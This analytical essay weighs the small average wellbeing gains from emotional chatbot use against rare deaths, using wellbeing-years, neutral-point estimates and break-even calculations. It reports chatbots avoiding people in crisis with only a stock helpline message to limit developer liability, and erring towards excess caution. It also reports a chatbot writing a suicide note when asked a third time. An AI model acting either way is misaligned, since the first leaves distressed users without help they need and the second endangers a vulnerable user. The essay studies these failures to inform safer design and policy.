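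Participants can supply some of the data themselves. In the follow-up to the ChatGPT experiment, 326 of 442 people agreed to share records of how often and how long they had used ChatGPT. The group that had taken the long break said they were still using AI less than the other group, but the shared records showed no significant difference. The people who refused to share may have differed from those who agreed, or participants may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A company could help determine which explanation is right by releasing usage totals for everyone who had consented.

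## Adding small common effects to rare severe ones

Suppose researchers completed all these studies and knew both the average effect of emotional use and the number of deaths it causes or prevents. They would have a small change in a wellbeing score on one side and a count of deaths on the other. To combine them into a net effect, they would have to choose:

- an outcome scale, such as loneliness or satisfaction with life
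- a time span, such as an evening, a month or ten years
- a comparison, such as no chatbot or a differently designed one
- a population, such as all users, emotional users or users under 18
- a rule for adding one person's gain to another person's loss

The total can change depending on what chatbot use is compared with and who is counted. A companion chatbot might leave a widower better off than an evening alone would, but worse off than a chatbot that encouraged him to ring his son. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) includes both kinds of comparison in its test of harm, with a world without the companion and with a better design. A total for users alone also leaves out the friends who hear from them less.

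### The wellbeing-year

Economists can measure such totals in wellbeing-years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) recommends the unit for judging public policies in Britain, and the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) keeps the same definition. *The WELLBY* (Krekel and Frijters, 2024) describes how analysts around the world now collect measured effects on wellbeing for use in future appraisals.

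The score comes from a survey question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" An effect lasting less than a year counts in proportion, so a one-point change lasting six months is half a wellbeing-year. HM Treasury cites a British estimate that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, on top of the effect of lost income.

Under the usual rule for adding effects, every individual counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable (What Works Wellbeing, 2020). A rise from 3 to 4 is therefore worth the same as a rise from 7 to 8, whoever gets it.

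The choice of scale is more controversial. In *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues defend a single question about overall quality of life against two critics who prefer an index with several dimensions. This matters for chatbots because people can feel more cared for without becoming less lonely. HM Treasury is also less confident that life satisfaction captures minor changes, such as a few extra trips to the cinema. A total in wellbeing-years could therefore miss short-lived relief from using a chatbot.

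### What one death costs

To include deaths, analysts have to choose a neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give a formula for the value of extending a life. Turned round to give the cost of a death, and without discounting future years, it is roughly:

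cost of a death = (life satisfaction − neutral point) × years lost + other people's grief

*Living long and living well* (Layard and Oparina, 2021) puts the neutral point at 0 and average life satisfaction in rich countries at 7.5, so someone who dies 40 years early loses 7.5 × 40 = 300 wellbeing-years. HM Treasury counts 7 points for each healthy year, so a loss of 300 would take about 43 years. On Layard and Oparina's figures, a 16-year-old who would have lived to 80 loses 480. Grief adds less. If five relatives each lost 2 points for three years, they would lose another 30 in total.

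These calculations rightly use an ordinary person's life satisfaction. Most suicidal crises pass, and using a score taken during one would make a depressed person's death count for less.

The neutral point is much less certain. Dupret and Plant collected eight survey estimates, which average 2.82 but range from 0.56 to 6.05, partly because the surveys asked different questions. With a neutral point of 5, the death counts as a loss of 100 instead of 300. A longer life would also count as a loss for anyone whose satisfaction stayed below 5, which is one reason to think 5 is too high. Happier Lives Institute's *The elephant in the bednet* also includes the Epicurean view, held by some philosophers, that death isn't bad for the person who dies. On that view, only the grief would remain in the formula.

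### A worked total

Take 100 million emotional users, and assume that a chatbot raises their life satisfaction by an average of 0.01 points for a year. This would happen if one user in a hundred answered one point higher and nobody else changed. The gain is:

100 million × 0.01 points × 1 year = 1 million wellbeing-years

At 300 wellbeing-years each, about 3,300 deaths would cancel the gain. The Green Book calls this a switching value. It is useful when nobody knows the true number of deaths, because people can still ask whether 3,300 is plausible. At a rate of 12 per 100,000, about 12,000 of these users would die by suicide in a year anyway, so 3,300 more would be a 28 percent increase. If the average gain were only 0.001 points, an increase of about 3 percent would cancel it, and nobody could detect an increase that small.

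The number of users affects the total but not the level of risk at which harm and benefit balance:

break-even risk = average gain ÷ cost of one death = 0.01 ÷ 300 = 1 death per 30,000 users a year

The gain of 0.01 points is a made-up figure, and current trials could not confirm it. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the confidence interval for emotional health extended about 0.05 SD either way. If life satisfaction has an SD of about 2 points, that is 0.1 points per person, or 10 million wellbeing-years either way for 100 million people over a year. So we can't tell from this trial even whether the total is positive or negative.

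The real uncertainty is even greater, because that interval comes from comparing warm chatbots with cold ones, not with no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also used other scales, so converting their results to points of life satisfaction requires an assumption, and so does extending them from four weeks to a year. A trial would need about 628,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.01 points, or 0.005 SD.

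The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Total from the average effect, in wellbeing-years | Cost of one death | Deaths that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 million | 300 | 3,300 |
| Neutral point is 2.82, not 0 | +1 million | 187 | 5,300 |
| Neutral point is 5, not 0 | +1 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| Gain lasts four weeks, not a year | +77,000 | 300 | 260 |
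| Average gain is 0.1 points | +10 million | 300 | 33,000 |
| Average *loss* is 0.1 points | −10 million | 300 | No gain to cancel |

The average effect matters most, because it is the only one of these assumptions that can turn the gain into a loss. How long the effect lasts also matters a great deal, more than the philosophical dispute about the neutral point. Even the number of deaths matters less than the average effect. If chatbots doubled the number of suicides among these users, the extra 12,000 deaths would mean a loss of 3.6 million wellbeing-years, about a third of the uncertainty in either direction from the average effect.

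The size of a nonfatal harm depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose chatbots caused psychosis in one user in 10,000, or 10,000 people in all, and each lost 3 points of life satisfaction. If they recovered after a year, the loss would be 30,000 wellbeing-years. If they stayed ill for 30 years, it would be 900,000, nearly the whole gain in the first row of the table. A total also leaves out any harm nobody has measured. The psychiatrist John Torous notes in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* that researchers have neither a list of the harms AI causes nor methods to measure them, and that less severe harms need attention as well as suicide.

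### Can small comforts outweigh deaths?

Many people will find it absurd that an improvement too small to notice could outweigh 3,000 deaths. Each of the 100 million users gains a hundredth of a point, and none of them could reasonably ask a stranger to die for it. Critics of adding up such gains argue that the total doesn't change that, since no single person experiences the million wellbeing-years.

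Defenders can reply that people often accept small risks of death for modest benefits, for example when they drive to a restaurant. HM Treasury values a wellbeing-year at £13,000, so 0.01 points for a year is worth £130. Layard and Oparina report that the British government values a prevented death at £1.6 million, based on what people say they would pay to reduce small risks. Avoiding a 1 in 30,000 risk of death would then be worth about £53, and an average user might sensibly accept that risk for a benefit of £130. But people ask for almost five times as much to give up safety they already have as they would pay for more of it. That would raise the £53 to about £260, which is more than the benefit.

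The reply also assumes that everyone faces a similar risk. A man in a manic episode probably faces a much higher risk than the average user, and he cannot easily judge it.

A total also doesn't show who is worse off. Suppose 90 million adults gain 0.02 points each and 10 million minors lose 0.08 points each. The sum is again 1 million wellbeing-years, but it would be 1.8 million if the minors had been unaffected. Publishing results for each group answers much of this objection, and HM Treasury tells analysts to look beyond averages to the people a policy affects worst. But separate results don't settle how much extra weight those people should get. Layard and Oparina give misery no extra weight because people disagree about the ethics, although equal weights are an ethical choice too.

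A company should fix a preventable design fault whatever the total of benefits and harms. If a chatbot will write a suicide note when someone asks for the third time, fixing that fault would preserve the comfort it gives other users and might prevent some deaths. The repaired chatbot would also score higher in a calculation of wellbeing-years, so the company can't defend the fault by pointing to millions of satisfied customers.

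### The cost of withdrawing support

Some safety measures take something away from other users, which makes it hard to avoid weighing gains against losses. A regulator who refuses to add them up is still making a decision, even by leaving chatbots alone.

In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that some chatbots avoid people in crisis mainly to protect their developers from liability. A teenager who admits to distress for the first time and gets only a standard helpline message may feel dismissed and not try again. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to ask directly about the level of risk, stay in the conversation, and help the person make a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. They model this on teachers and religious leaders who learn to recognise a crisis and connect people to help.

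Miers and Yeh similarly warn, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, that making companies liable for these conversations could discourage people from disclosing distress. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement of how many people an avoidant chatbot harms. Several of Kaveladze's co-authors work for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot and would benefit from the legal protection they propose for developers who follow agreed guidelines.

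Some people seem to have little other support. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, describes members who used a companion as a last resort after bad experiences with human help. A language model classified 25.4 percent of posts as reporting a clear net benefit and 3.0 percent as reporting clear net harm. People who join such a community are likely to be fond of their companions, so the ratio is weak evidence about users in general.

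*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a platform changed or withdrew a companion. In the related Reddit forums, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several of these increases were larger when the change removed more of what sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users less help with the transition.

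The size of the average increase is doubtful because Do and colleagues included a change only if users had reacted badly to it or the companion had disappeared completely. Forum posts also over-represent upset users. Still, the increase gives companies good reason to warn users and help them find other support before withdrawing a companion.

### Three decisions and the evidence each one needs

To decide whether to fix a known failure, a company needs evidence that the failure occurs and that the fix works without causing a worse one, but it doesn't need to know the chatbot's average effect on wellbeing. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), whose team included researchers at Microsoft AI, tested 15 chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of emergencies in 23 of 410 test runs (5.6 percent), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to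 48 hours. Across all cases, they tended to err towards too much caution. A developer could fix the fault, run the same cases again, and check that the chatbot hadn't started sending people with ordinary worries to hospital. Short written cases can't show whether a safeguard keeps working through a four-hour conversation, so testers need long conversations too.

To decide whether to restrict a group such as minors, regulators would need evidence about that group, and averages from trials of adults are a poor substitute. The evidence would need to show how minors fare with and without access, what they do when they can't use the chatbots, and how many get around the restriction. A study comparing people just below and just above Character.AI's age limit could answer part of this, but only for people close to 18.

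Weaker evidence can justify partial restrictions, because they leave most ordinary help in place. *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling*, a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, proposes that platforms check ages and perhaps answer only questions of medium risk or lower for children and adolescents. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to do more for adults and older adolescents in crisis, but they also accept stricter safeguards for younger children. A complete ban could cut some teenagers off from their only confidant, so it needs stronger evidence that they would be safer without chatbots.

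Promoting chatbots as support requires the strongest evidence, because a health service that recommends one exposes people who might never have used it. The service would need randomized trials against whatever those patients would otherwise get, and a way to detect severe harm afterwards. If patients gained an average of 0.1 points for a year, one additional death in every 3,000 would cancel the benefit. A trial of 500 patients with no deaths could not rule out that risk, because the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 167. The existing trials of therapy chatbots may justify offering those products, with monitoring, to people who would otherwise be on a waiting list. They don't justify telling the same people to confide in ChatGPT, or replacing a therapist they already have with a chatbot.
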